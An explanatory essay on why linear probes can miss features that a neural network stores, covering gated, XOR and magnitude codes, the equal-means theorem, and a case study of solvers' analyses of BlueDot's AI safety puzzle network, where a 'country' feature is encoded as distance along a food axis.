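# Why a linear probe can miss a feature that a network has stored: gated and second-order structure in activations

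## What does a linear probe measure, and what does a score at chance seem to say?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for the input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In current language models, this vector usually has thousands of entries, few of which a person can interpret individually. Probing is a common way to find out what a vector contains. A researcher picks a property of the input, collects activation vectors for many inputs with and without it, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart from the vectors alone.

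The property a probe tests for is called a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to every input text, so "mentions a country" is a feature of a sentence whether or not any network represents it. Other definitions exist, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three candidates because a satisfactory one was so hard to give. Defining features by input is practical for probing because training a probe requires labels, and the labels come from the input. A probe's target is the feature it has to learn.

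The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. In its usual form this is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the activation vector, w the list of weights, b the constant, and p the probability that the probe assigns to "yes". The probe answers "yes" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when w·h + b is above zero. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the network's own weights frozen. The probe places one flat boundary in the space of activation vectors, at right angles to the direction w. Its output for an input depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

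A probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations, so its accuracy is measured as the share of correct labels on inputs held out of training. Chance is the accuracy a guesser would reach without seeing the activations, and it depends on the dataset. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues tried to recover simple facts about a sentence from a single vector. They balanced two of their tasks so that chance was 50%. A third task sorted sentences into eight bins by length, and always guessing the most common bin would have been right 20.1% of the time.

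AUC, or AUROC, does not depend on the mix of labels. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is always 0.5. If nine texts in ten mention a country, a probe that outputs "yes" for every text has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of 0.5.

### Where linear probes came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image networks and likened the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. At every layer they trained a separate linear classifier to predict the class of the image. In ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the error of these probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. (To keep the probes small they pooled each channel of a layer over the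 whole image, and some of the early failure may come from that.)

The fall in probe error with depth looks paradoxical. A layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the class than that layer did. Alain and Bengio concluded that a network distils information into a convenient form, and that their probes measure how convenient that form is. They compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of its raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the picture lets a person recognise the danger in time. I think their smallest experiment shows this more clearly than the large ones, because it has no pooling to complicate the result.

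In a digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, probe error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, and the largest drop came at the first non-linearity. Random layers cannot add information about digits, so they only rearranged what was already there.

Good scores can also be hard to interpret, because a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low, and lists the baselines that researchers compare such a score with: always guessing the most common label, probing a simpler representation, and probing a randomised copy of the same network.

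Alain and Bengio nevertheless describe probing as a way to test whether a given part of the model contains any information about some factor. A linear probe can show that such information is present but not that it is absent, and much of the trouble with scores at chance comes from treating them as proof of absence.

### Why linear probes became the default

Some early probes were non-linear. Adi and colleagues used a classifier with a hidden layer, an intermediate step that lets it combine activations in non-linear ways. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, developed a parallel method for recurrent networks that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, and used it to test hypotheses about what information the networks represent at each step. Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes partly because training one is a convex problem, so the search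 cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

The more important reason is that a richer probe may itself learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a high score means that the network encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the linguistic task. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random part-of-speech tag. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word got which tag. The results below are for activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

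| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on random labels, which it could only memorise. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, scoring 71.2% on random labels, so it has "little capacity" only compared with other probes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) ran a similar comparison on 25 language models, with ridge regression as the linear probe. When the task was to identify a word's base form, the probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate in most layers but less selective, and the paper attributes some of its extra accuracy to memorisation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving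 Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses this kind of check, reporting each probe's AUC minus that of a control probe.

Another argument for linear probes is that they are restricted in roughly the same way as a neuron in the network's next layer. In a passage that Garg and colleagues quote, Elhage and colleagues point out that a typical layer applies a linear function and then a non-linearity. A neuron in the next layer therefore also starts from a weighted sum, and it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

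The inference that a network hasn't stored a feature because a linear probe scores at chance relies on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network stores each feature as a direction, so an activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. As researchers commonly use it, the hypothesis also implies that each feature's value can be recovered by a weighted sum of the activations.

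### Present, readable, used

Researchers have used probe scores to support three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the feature is present, meaning that some function of the activation vectors, however complicated, could recover it. Hewitt and Liang note that if a vector preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In this sense, the feature "lion" is already present in the raw pixels of a photograph of a lion.

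A linear probe directly tests a stronger claim, that the feature is linearly readable. Garg and colleagues show that this claim is stronger even than linear storage. Suppose a network stores m features as directions and at most k are active at once. A non-linear decoder can recover them all from a number of neurons that grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas linear probes need a number that grows roughly as k². Linear probes need more neurons because of interference, in which the weights that read one feature also pick up a little of the others and the errors add up.

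The third claim is that the network uses the feature, meaning that its output depends on it. A probe score alone cannot support this, because the researcher trains the probe after the network has finished learning, and the probe is not part of the network. Belinkov describes evidence both for and against a link between probe scores and use. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. A high probe score for a property did not reliably predict a large loss in the model's performance when the property was removed. A network may therefore not use a feature that a linear probe can read. It could also use a feature that no linear probe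 can read, because its later layers are non-linear.

### From "chance" to "absent"

A linear probe that scores at chance can seem to show that the network has not stored the feature. Adi and colleagues started from a version of this inference, that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it. They added the hedge "or rather, not encoded in a useful way", and their classifier was not linear, which makes the inference safer in their work than in many later studies. Belinkov found the same interpretation of low scores elsewhere in the literature.

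To conclude from a linear probe's chance score that a network has not stored a feature, one must also assume that the network would have stored it in a linearly readable form. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis applied to that feature. If nobody has checked it, the score gives little reason to believe the feature is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus in similar terms, saying that a negative result is weak evidence and shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. Some researchers do check. When a linear probe scored low in one experiment, *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated the measurement with a one-hidden-layer probe, which recovered nothing extra.

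A linear probe can score at chance on a feature that the network has stored, as a toy case with two activations shows. Suppose h₁ is positive for questions and negative for statements, while mentioning a country shifts h₂ in one direction for questions and in the opposite direction for statements.

| Text | h₁ | h₂ | Mentions a country? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement, no country | −1 | −1 | no |
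| Statement, country | −1 | +1 | yes |
| Question, country | +1 | −1 | yes |
| Question, no country | +1 | +1 | no |

Within statements or within questions, h₂ is enough to identify the target, but positive means "yes" for statements and negative means "yes" for questions. Sentence type therefore acts as a gate, a second variable that sets which sign of h₂ means "yes". On a plot, the rows are the four corners of a square, with the "yes" corners diagonally opposite each other. This is the XOR pattern, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds (here, that h₁ is positive and that h₂ is positive).

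If we pool the two kinds of text, no single weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, is above zero for both "yes" rows and below zero for both "no" rows. The activations in the two "yes" rows cancel, so their scores add up to 2b, and b would have to be positive. The activations in the two "no" rows also cancel, so their scores add up to 2b too, and b would have to be negative.

If the four rows are equally common, logistic regression sets both weights to zero and outputs 0.5 for every text. A threshold set by hand can still separate one corner from the rest and label three of the four rows correctly, which is why AUC is useful alongside accuracy. The AUC is 0.5 for every choice of weights because, apart from the constant b, the two "yes" rows always get scores of equal size and opposite sign, as do the two "no" rows, so neither group ranks above the other overall. The probe's failure depends on the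 two groups having the same average activation vector, not on there being only four points.

The two activations still determine the target exactly, because the negative of their product is +1 for every text that mentions a country and −1 for every text that does not. A researcher who relies on the linear probe here will wrongly conclude that the network has not stored the feature.

The obvious remedy is a probe that can multiply activations, but it can lead to the opposite error of calling a feature stored when the probe itself computed it. Suppose the four pairs of numbers stay the same, but h₂ is now positive for texts in the past tense and negative for all others. The network then stores two ordinary features, each readable with a single weight. A probe with products will still score perfectly on the target "either a question or in the past tense, but not both", even though the network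 may never have combined the two features.

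## When exactly does a linear probe fall to chance?

In the toy case of questions and statements, the linear probe failed because texts that mention a country and texts that do not have the same average activation vector. More generally, for any set of activation vectors with yes/no labels, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the two groups have equal means. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves this as part of its work on concept erasure, which means editing a network's activations so that classifiers can no longer find a chosen feature in them. Belrose and colleagues wanted an edit that defeats every linear classifier while changing the vectors as little as possible, so they needed to know exactly when a linear classifier fails.

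### The equal-means theorem

The theorem defines "no better than a constant guess" in terms of a loss, which measures how bad a given score is for a given label. The loss must be convex, meaning that on a graph of loss against score, a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below the curve. Cross-entropy (which logistic regression minimises), squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex.

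Let y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and suppose that both answers occur. The following statements are then equivalent:

- The "yes" inputs and the "no" inputs have the same mean activation vector.
- Every activation has zero covariance with y.
- Under any convex loss, no weighted sum plus a constant has a lower expected loss than the best constant alone.

The first two are the same statement in different notation. If π is the share of "yes" inputs and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means, then

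Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is zero exactly when the means coincide.

If the "yes" and "no" groups have the same mean activation μ, a linear probe can achieve no lower loss than a constant score. The probe gives an activation h the score w·h + c. Because the loss is convex in the score, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that group's average score, by Jensen's inequality. Both groups have the same average score, w·μ + c, so giving every input that score cannot raise the average loss in either group.

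Conversely, if a logistic regression can't beat the best constant prediction, then Cov(h, y) is zero and the class means are equal. Suppose the regression starts with all its weights at zero and the best constant, so that it outputs π for every input. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is then −Cov(h, y). If the covariance isn't zero, a small step of w in its direction lowers the loss below that of the constant prediction.

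Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe the same situation in terms of information. They use V-information, which is the amount by which the best probe in a family V lowers the cross-entropy compared with the best constant prediction. This equals mutual information if V contains every function, but if V contains only linear probes, it is zero whenever the class means coincide, however much a richer family could extract. Their illustration has four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, labelled so that a yes/no linear probe fails. A linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the label. The softmax step that picks the winning class supplies the non-linearity that the yes/no probe lacks.

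A nonlinear probe can still find a feature when the classes have equal mean activations. EleutherAI, which developed the erasure method, warns that a variant that uses each input's true label can remove all the linear information about the feature while increasing the information that nonlinear probes can extract.

The theorem is about average loss, whereas AUC measures ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that equal means do not force every weighted sum to have an AUC of 0.5. Suppose that along some direction all the "yes" inputs lie at 0, while two thirds of the "no" inputs lie at −1 and one third at +2. Both groups average 0, yet a "yes" input outranks a "no" input two times in three. Equal means do imply that a probe trained to the optimum with a strictly convex loss, such as cross-entropy, gives every input the same score, so its AUC on the training data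 is exactly 0.5. Training would therefore not find the useful ranking in this example.

### Gated codes

The theorem makes it easy to construct features that a linear probe misses. Let the target s be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", let the gate g be +1 or −1, and suppose for now that all four combinations are equally common. Take two directions v and u, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and let the network store

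h = s·g·v + g·u

The questions and statements were an example of this code, with g equal to +1 for questions, u pointing along the first activation, and v pointing in the negative direction along the second.

The terms s·g·v and g·u both cancel when averaged over both gate values, so the "yes" and "no" means are both zero and the linear probe fails. For a fixed g, the two means are g(u + v) and g(u − v), which differ by 2g·v. A within-context probe, trained and tested only on texts that share a gate value, therefore classifies the target perfectly. The probe's direction reverses when the gate changes, so a probe that has learned to use v in one context gives the wrong answer for every text in the other.

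The vector still determines the target without help, because multiplying its projections onto v and u removes the gate:

(v·h)(u·h) = (s·g)(g) = s·g² = s

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested this case on synthetic data. They placed two ±1 variables in a 64-dimensional space using a random linear map plus a shift, so that the relevant directions did not line up with individual coordinates. They then trained probes to predict whether the two variables were equal. Linear probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, with a spread of 0.010 over five random seeds. Probes that could also use squares and products of coordinates scored 1.000.

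This recovery depends on the gate's own term, g·u. If u = 0, the vector is s·g·v, which equals v half the time and −v half the time whether the target is "yes" or "no". The two groups then have identical distributions as well as identical means, so no probe of any kind can recover s from h. He et al. describe the same case with fair coin flips. An embedding that holds only the XOR of two independent flips is independent of each flip, but anyone who knows one flip can work out the other from the embedding.

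The gate must then come from outside the vector. A later layer might get it from another token. A within-context probe would still score perfectly, but only because the researcher supplied the gate by sorting the texts. This would show that the vector and the gate together determine the target, which is a weaker finding than that the vector determines it alone.

### Magnitude codes

A network can also hide a feature from linear probes with a single direction. Let p be the projection of the activation vector onto that direction, and let

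p = g(a − b·s)

where a and b are fixed numbers. The gate sets the sign and the target sets the size. With a balanced gate, each size is positive as often as it is negative, so both groups average zero. Squaring removes the gate, since g² and s² are both 1:

p² = a² + b² − 2ab·s

With a = 2 and b = 1, the sizes are 1 and 3:

| Target s | Gate g | p | p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (yes) | +1 | +1 | 1 |
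| +1 (yes) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 (no) | +1 | +3 | 9 |
| −1 (no) | −1 | −3 | 9 |

The "yes" texts lie in the middle of the axis and the "no" texts at both ends, so no single threshold on p separates them, but a threshold of 5 on p² does. When the gate is fixed, a threshold on p is enough, because p is either 1 or 3 in one context and either −1 or −3 in the other.

Multiplying out the brackets gives p = a·g − b·s·g, which puts the two parts of the gated code, the gate g and its product with the target, s·g, on one axis instead of two. Squaring p multiplies these parts together, and the target appears in the cross term, −2ab·s. This term disappears if a or b is zero. With b = 0, the projection contains only the gate. With a = 0, the projection is −b·s·g, and its square is b² for every text, so squaring cannot recover the target. This is the pure XOR case, where the target affects only the sign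 of p, and the sign doesn't reveal the target unless the gate is known. If a separate axis carries g, the product of the two projections recovers the target. If none does, the vector is the one with u = 0.

The two-axis gated code also contains a magnitude code. Its projection onto u + v is g(1 + s), which is ±2 for every "yes" text and 0 for every "no" text. The same feature can therefore appear to be stored in a size or in a product of signs, depending on which axes the researcher looks along. In a space with thousands of activations, nobody knows the right axes in advance, so a degree-2 probe normally includes both the squares of activations and the products of different activations.

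The theorem also applies when h includes the squares and pairwise products of the activations, so a degree-2 probe falls to chance exactly when the averages of the activations, squares and products all match between "yes" and "no". Two gates are enough to cause this. Suppose the network stores s·g₁·g₂ on one axis, g₁ on another and g₂ on a third, and the gates are balanced and independent. Then no square or pairwise product differs on average between "yes" and "no", but the product of all three axes still equals s. Lee and Kondor tested a related family of parity problems, with N from 2 to 8. Polynomial probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance in every case, and probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points.

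### When the gate is not balanced

The means cancel exactly only if both gate values are equally common, which few natural datasets would guarantee. Suppose the gate is +1 in a fraction q of the texts, regardless of the target's value. In the gated code, the mean activations for the two target values then differ by 2(2q − 1)v. With a 70/30 gate, this difference is 0.8v, compared with 2v within a single context, so a linear probe performs above chance, but poorly.

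The four combinations of target and gate now make up 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% of the texts. Logistic regression puts all its weight on v, and outputs 0.7 where the projection onto v is positive and 0.3 where it is negative. It is right whenever the gate has its more common value, so its accuracy is 70% and its AUC is 0.70. A different line can reach 85% accuracy by separating one corner from the other three, as in the toy case, so that it misclassifies only one of the rare combinations. The same calculation gives the values for other splits.

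| Gate split | Accuracy of logistic regression | AUC of logistic regression | Accuracy of the best line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

The best accuracies are the same for the magnitude code with sizes 1 and 3. A probe that calls every text with p above 2 a "no" and every other text a "yes" gets three of the four combinations right. Those three make up 75% of the texts when the gate is balanced and 85% when it is split 70/30.

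In the balanced case, the 75% is consistent with the theorem, even though every direction has an AUC of 0.5. The theorem limits a linear probe to doing no better than a constant only when the loss is convex. The share of wrong answers is not convex, because an answer just on the wrong side of the threshold counts the same as one far beyond it, so Jensen's inequality does not apply. Equal means give the two groups the same average score, but a threshold can still split them in different proportions.

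Cross-entropy training will not find the 75% line, because its optimum has zero weights. Hinge loss is convex but not strictly convex, and on the four corners many settings with nonzero weights have the same loss as the zero-weight solution, including some that label three corners correctly. A linear support vector machine could therefore reach 75% accuracy on a feature where logistic regression gets 50%, even though its scores don't rank "yes" above "no" overall. Tuning the threshold for accuracy on labelled data can produce the same gap.

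For the same reason, a middling score is ambiguous. An AUC of 0.70 could come from a feature that the network stores linearly but noisily, or from one that it stores perfectly behind a 70/30 gate. If the researcher knows the gate, within-context probes can distinguish the two, because holding the gate fixed raises the score to 1.0 in the gated case and changes it little in the noisy one. The pooled probe's score also depends on which texts the researcher collected. Adding texts with the rarer gate value would lower it towards chance, even though the network had not changed.

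### Equal means without a sign flip

The effect of imbalance is one part of a general formula. He and colleagues split the pooled covariance between activations and target into a part from within each gate value and a part that passes through the gate. In the present notation,

Cov(h, s) = q·c₊ + (1 − q)·c₋ + q(1 − q)(m₊ − m₋)(t₊ − t₋)

Here c₊ and c₋ are the covariances of the activations with the target among texts with g = +1 and g = −1. For the same two groups, m₊ and m₋ are the mean activation vectors, and t₊ and t₋ are the mean target values. The linear probe falls to chance exactly when the whole sum is zero.

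In the balanced gated code, c₊ is v and c₋ is −v, so they cancel. The last term is zero because the target is equally common in both contexts. With a 70/30 gate, the sum is 0.7v − 0.3v = 0.4v. A network might also store a feature partly in a fixed direction and partly in one that flips. The fixed part then remains after pooling, and a linear probe can use it.

The sum can also vanish when the feature points in the same direction in both contexts, if the target and gate are associated in the data. Suppose the vector contains a single activation, h = s − 2g, and the gate matches the target in 75% of texts. Three quarters of the "yes" texts lie at −1 and the rest at +3, while three quarters of the "no" texts lie at +1 and the rest at −3. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression outputs a constant, even though "yes" lies 2 above "no" within each context. On average, the gate term lowers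 the "yes" texts by as much as the target raises them. If another activation carried g, a linear probe could use it to cancel the gate term and would succeed.

He and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in image embeddings they had edited with the erasure method of *LEACE*. In their medical dataset of 19,237 chest radiographs, the target was whether a chest tube was visible, and the gate was whether the patient had a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The edit equalised the pooled means, so a linear probe for the tube had to be at chance on the data used to fit it. Classifiers could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

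The paper also tested four vision models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and information of this kind survived the edit in all four. The formula explains why some of it had to survive. If target and gate are associated and the edited vectors still have different means for the two gate values, the last term is not zero, and only a covariance within at least one context can cancel it. These results are good evidence that a linear probe can be at chance on pooled data even when the target is linearly readable in context. However, the researchers imposed the equal means in these experiments, so the results do not show that networks arrive at such an arrangement through ordinary training.

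### Chance in a finite sample

In real activations, the sample means of two groups are never exactly equal, even if their true means are. He and colleagues show that after they edit embeddings to remove this difference, the squared difference between the means on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples used to fit the edit. The ratio of dimensions to examples also matters for an ordinary probe, which can fit accidental differences between the groups in its training data.

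Held-out scores will then scatter around 0.5, and in a carefully balanced dataset they can fall systematically below it. Suppose the two groups have exactly equal means over the whole dataset, and a researcher trains on 80% of each group. If the training means differ by chance, the means of the remaining 20% must differ by four times as much in the opposite direction. The probe learns the training difference and then ranks the test texts backwards. An AUC clearly below 0.5 is therefore more likely to reflect how the researcher split the data than anything in the network. Testing on fresh, independently drawn texts removes the effect.

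### Zero bits apart, one bit together

We can describe the failure using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A balanced yes/no target s has one bit of uncertainty. In the balanced gated code, the projection onto v is s·g, which is positive half the time whatever s is, so on its own it carries 0 bits about s. The projection onto u is g, which is independent of s and also carries 0 bits about it. Together, the two projections determine s and carry the full bit.

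Information theorists call this synergy. Williams and Beer's *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) proposed a way to divide the information that several sources carry about a variable, separating synergy from redundancy, which is the information that each source provides on its own. Griffith and Koch's *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical example of synergy. With a 70/30 gate, the projection onto v alone carries about 0.12 bits and the projection onto u still carries none, so about 0.88 of the one bit is synergy. The V-information of linear probes is also 0.12 bits, because logistic regression extracts all the information in the projection onto v and nothing more.

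These figures depend on the choice of axes. The projection onto the diagonal u + v is enough to determine the bit, since its absolute value is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the magnitude code, p alone also determines the target, yet the V-information of linear probes is still zero when the gate is balanced.

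## What does such a feature look like in a network where the answer is known?

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026) is a small neural network that stores one feature in an unusual way. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offered cash prizes for the best explanations. According to the puzzle page, the network predicts eight yes/no features of a short text, and all but one of them have their own direction after a layer called L. Entrants had to identify the exception, describe how layer L stores it, and train another network that stores a feature in an even stranger way. BlueDot lists about 150 correct submissions, and several entrants published their analyses.

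The network starts with a pretrained sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose weights stay frozen. The encoder turns a text into 384 numbers by averaging over its tokens, and a five-layer classifier takes these numbers as input. After most of its layers, the classifier applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Its last layer outputs eight separate probabilities, one each for number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. Several can be high at once. For example, "Did Anna like the soup?" is a question that mentions a person and a food. Layer L consists of the second hidden layer's 64 activations after the ReLU.

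Country is the odd feature. One solver trained two probes per feature on the layer-L activations, a linear probe (logistic regression) and a small neural network with one hidden layer. For the seven other features, the linear probes had AUCs between 0.995 and 1.000, and the neural-network probes differed by at most 0.001. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural-network probe had 0.987. Country and food are statistically independent in the data, so an association between them cannot have cancelled the signal.

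Layer L must contain information about country, despite the linear probe's score. The later layers receive only the 64 activations of layer L, and the network's final answer on country is right for about 96% of texts.

### How the linear copy disappears

A team of solvers trained linear probes for country at successive layers. Accuracy was 99% in the layer before L, 43% at layer L and 96% in the layer after it. The 43% is below chance, which may be due to how the texts were split into training and test sets. Probes for the other seven features all stayed above 97% at layer L. The network therefore has a linearly readable copy of country before layer L, loses it at L, and rebuilds it one layer later.

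The solver who took second place traced the loss to the ReLU. Layer L first computes 64 weighted sums and then sets the negative ones to zero. A linear probe can still read country between these two steps. Nearly all of the signal is in 53 of the 64 neurons, whose values are negative for almost every text. A linear probe on these 53 alone was right 98.1% of the time, while a probe on the other 11 was right 47.6% of the time. For example, suppose a neuron's value is −1 when the text mentions a country and −2 when it does not. These values separate the two groups perfectly, but the ReLU turns both into 0.

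After the ReLU, 53 of the 64 activations are zero for almost every text. The later layers must therefore get the country from the remaining 11 or so, where a linear probe does not detect it.

### Distance along the food axis

The solver who compared the two probes then tested possible shapes for the code, starting with the simplest. On a plot of the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, texts that mention a country lay towards the middle and the others lay farther out. Assigning each text to the group with the nearer average gave an accuracy of 49.5%. This rule also draws a flat boundary, so it fails for the same reason as the linear probe.

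Ranking texts by the length of their activation vectors did better, with an AUC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country have shorter vectors on average. But length adds up the squares of all 64 activations with equal weight, and many directions carry no information about country. A degree-2 probe can weight the directions differently, and it had an AUC of 0.973 when trained on the first eight principal components. The AUC was 0.86 with two components and levelled off at 0.99 with about twelve, which is consistent with only 11 neurons in the layer being regularly active.

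The weights that a degree-2 probe puts on squares and products define a set of perpendicular axes, called eigenvectors. Along each axis, the score depends on the squared distance from the centre multiplied by the axis's eigenvalue. In this probe, the eigenvalue largest in magnitude was −8.47 and the next was −2.58. The negative sign means the score for "country" falls as a text moves away from the centre in either direction along this axis. The dominant axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for all eight axes together.

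This dominant axis was close to the direction of the linear probe for food, which the network already uses. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. No other feature had a cosine above 0.4 in absolute value. The solver then discarded the degree-2 probe, projected each text onto the food direction, and squared the result. This single number predicted country with an AUC of 0.976.

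Two features therefore share one axis. The sign of the projection depends on whether the text mentions food, and its size is smaller when the text mentions a country. This is the magnitude code p = g(a − b·s), with food as the gate g and country as the target s. With the earlier values, a = 2 and b = 1, texts that mention a country lie at −1 or +1 on the food axis, and the others lie at −3 or +3.

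### A bullseye in two dimensions

The second-placed solver looked for a way to plot layer L and arrived at a somewhat different picture. Principal components gave only a shapeless blob, because they show where the activations spread out most, and the other seven features cause much of that spread. The solver therefore trained a probe that compressed the 64 activations into k weighted sums and then predicted country from those sums with a small neural network. Training chose the weights of the sums and of the small network together.

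With k = 2 the probe was 97.3% accurate, about the same as a probe that used all 64 activations (96.7%). With k = 1 it was still 94.7% accurate. Almost all of layer L's information about country therefore lies in a plane, and most of it lies along a line.

The two learned axes met at an angle of 61° and had unequal lengths, which would distort distances on a plot. The solver replaced them with perpendicular axes of equal length in the same plane. On the new axes, texts that mention a country form four small clusters around the centre, and texts that don't mention one lie farther out in the same four directions. Each direction corresponds to one combination of food and sentiment. A classifier that received only a text's direction from the centre was right about food 98.3% of the time and about sentiment 98.0% of the time, but about country only 46.3% of the time, because country is encoded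 in the distance from the centre.

The bullseye also existed before the ReLU. Classifying texts by their distance from the centre was 93.1% accurate on the values just before the ReLU and 94.8% accurate just after it. Weighted sums can rotate and stretch an arrangement of points but cannot create a new non-linear one, so the layer before L must already have encoded country both as a direction and as a distance. The ReLU removed the direction encoding and left the distance encoding almost intact.

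### Whether the network uses the bullseye

The second-place solver tested whether the network itself depends on this distance by editing activations at layer L and running the remaining layers on the result. Each edit changed a text's position in the plane and kept the other 62 dimensions of its activation vector fixed.

In one test, the solver set activations to points across the plane and recorded the network's output for each. The network predicted "country" inside an elliptical region around the centre and "no country" outside it. The network's later layers, not a probe, determine this boundary.

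Another test moved each text straight towards the centre or straight away from it. Inward moves flipped the network's country output for 82.1% of texts without a country, and outward moves flipped it for 99.2% of texts with one. The other seven outputs changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases. The inward moves may have worked less often partly because the boundary is an ellipse, so a point at a given distance from the centre can be inside it in one direction and outside it in another.

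These edits are much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. If distance in the plane only correlated with some other signal that the network used, changing the distance alone would not have changed the output. The edits also had little effect on the other outputs, whereas an edit that damaged the activations would probably have disturbed food and sentiment, which share the plane.

The solver also replaced each test text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, while the other features lost at most about two percentage points. This shows that the network can't detect country without the plane. The write-up also concludes that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane, which goes a little too far. The average position is presumably near the centre, where the network predicts "country" for almost any text, and this prediction could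 mask a weak copy elsewhere in the vector.

The solver also ran a check without a probe. For each text, it computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the 64 activations. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter the output fastest. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in the gradients across texts, so the gradients lie close to a plane.

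The gradient plane and the probe's plane partly overlapped, scoring 0.757 on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random planes about 0.18. The random value matches √(2/64), which suggests that the scale is a root-mean-square cosine. If so, 0.757 corresponds to a typical angle of about 41° between the planes. Some of this mismatch may be harmless, because most of the 64 dimensions belong to neurons that are almost always zero, and a probe's weights on those neurons have little effect on its output. Probes that started from other random seeds and ended up less accurate also had lower overlaps, around 0.33.

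### How the next layer recovers country

The linear copy of country returns in the layer after L, and a ReLU makes this possible as well. In the one-axis version of the code, two neurons are enough, because

|p| = ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p)

The first neuron is active only on the positive side of the axis and the second only on the negative side. Their sum is the text's distance from zero, so a linear probe on these two neurons can separate country from no country with a single threshold.

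The second-placed solver found the two-dimensional equivalent in the network. Of the 16 neurons in the next layer that matter most for country, nearly all have their own line across the plane. Each is zero on one side of its line and becomes more active as a text moves away from the line on the other side. The active sides face outward in different directions around the bullseye, so the sum of the 16 activations grows roughly with distance from the centre. The lines are spread unevenly around the bullseye, which makes the network's boundary an ellipse instead of a circle.

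### Is it an XOR with food?

The team that measured the linear probes layer by layer described the code differently, as an XOR between country and food. They projected every text onto the direction that separates country from no country among texts with the same food value. This projection doesn't separate the pooled texts, because the "yes" texts lie between two groups of "no" texts. The team then multiplied each projection by the sign of food, +1 or −1. A linear probe on the result was 93% accurate, up from 43% on the original activations.

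The three write-ups thus recover country with three different operations. (The scores are not comparable with one another, since one is an AUC and the others are accuracies.)

| Description of the code | Operation that recovers country | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the projection onto the food axis | Square the projection | AUC 0.976 |
| Distance from the centre of a plane | Small neural network on two learned coordinates | 97.3% accuracy |
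| XOR with food | Multiply a projection by the sign of food | 93% accuracy |

The algebra of the magnitude code shows that squaring and multiplying by the sign of food are nearly the same operation. Multiplying p = g(a − b·s) by g gives

g·p = g²(a − b·s) = a − b·s

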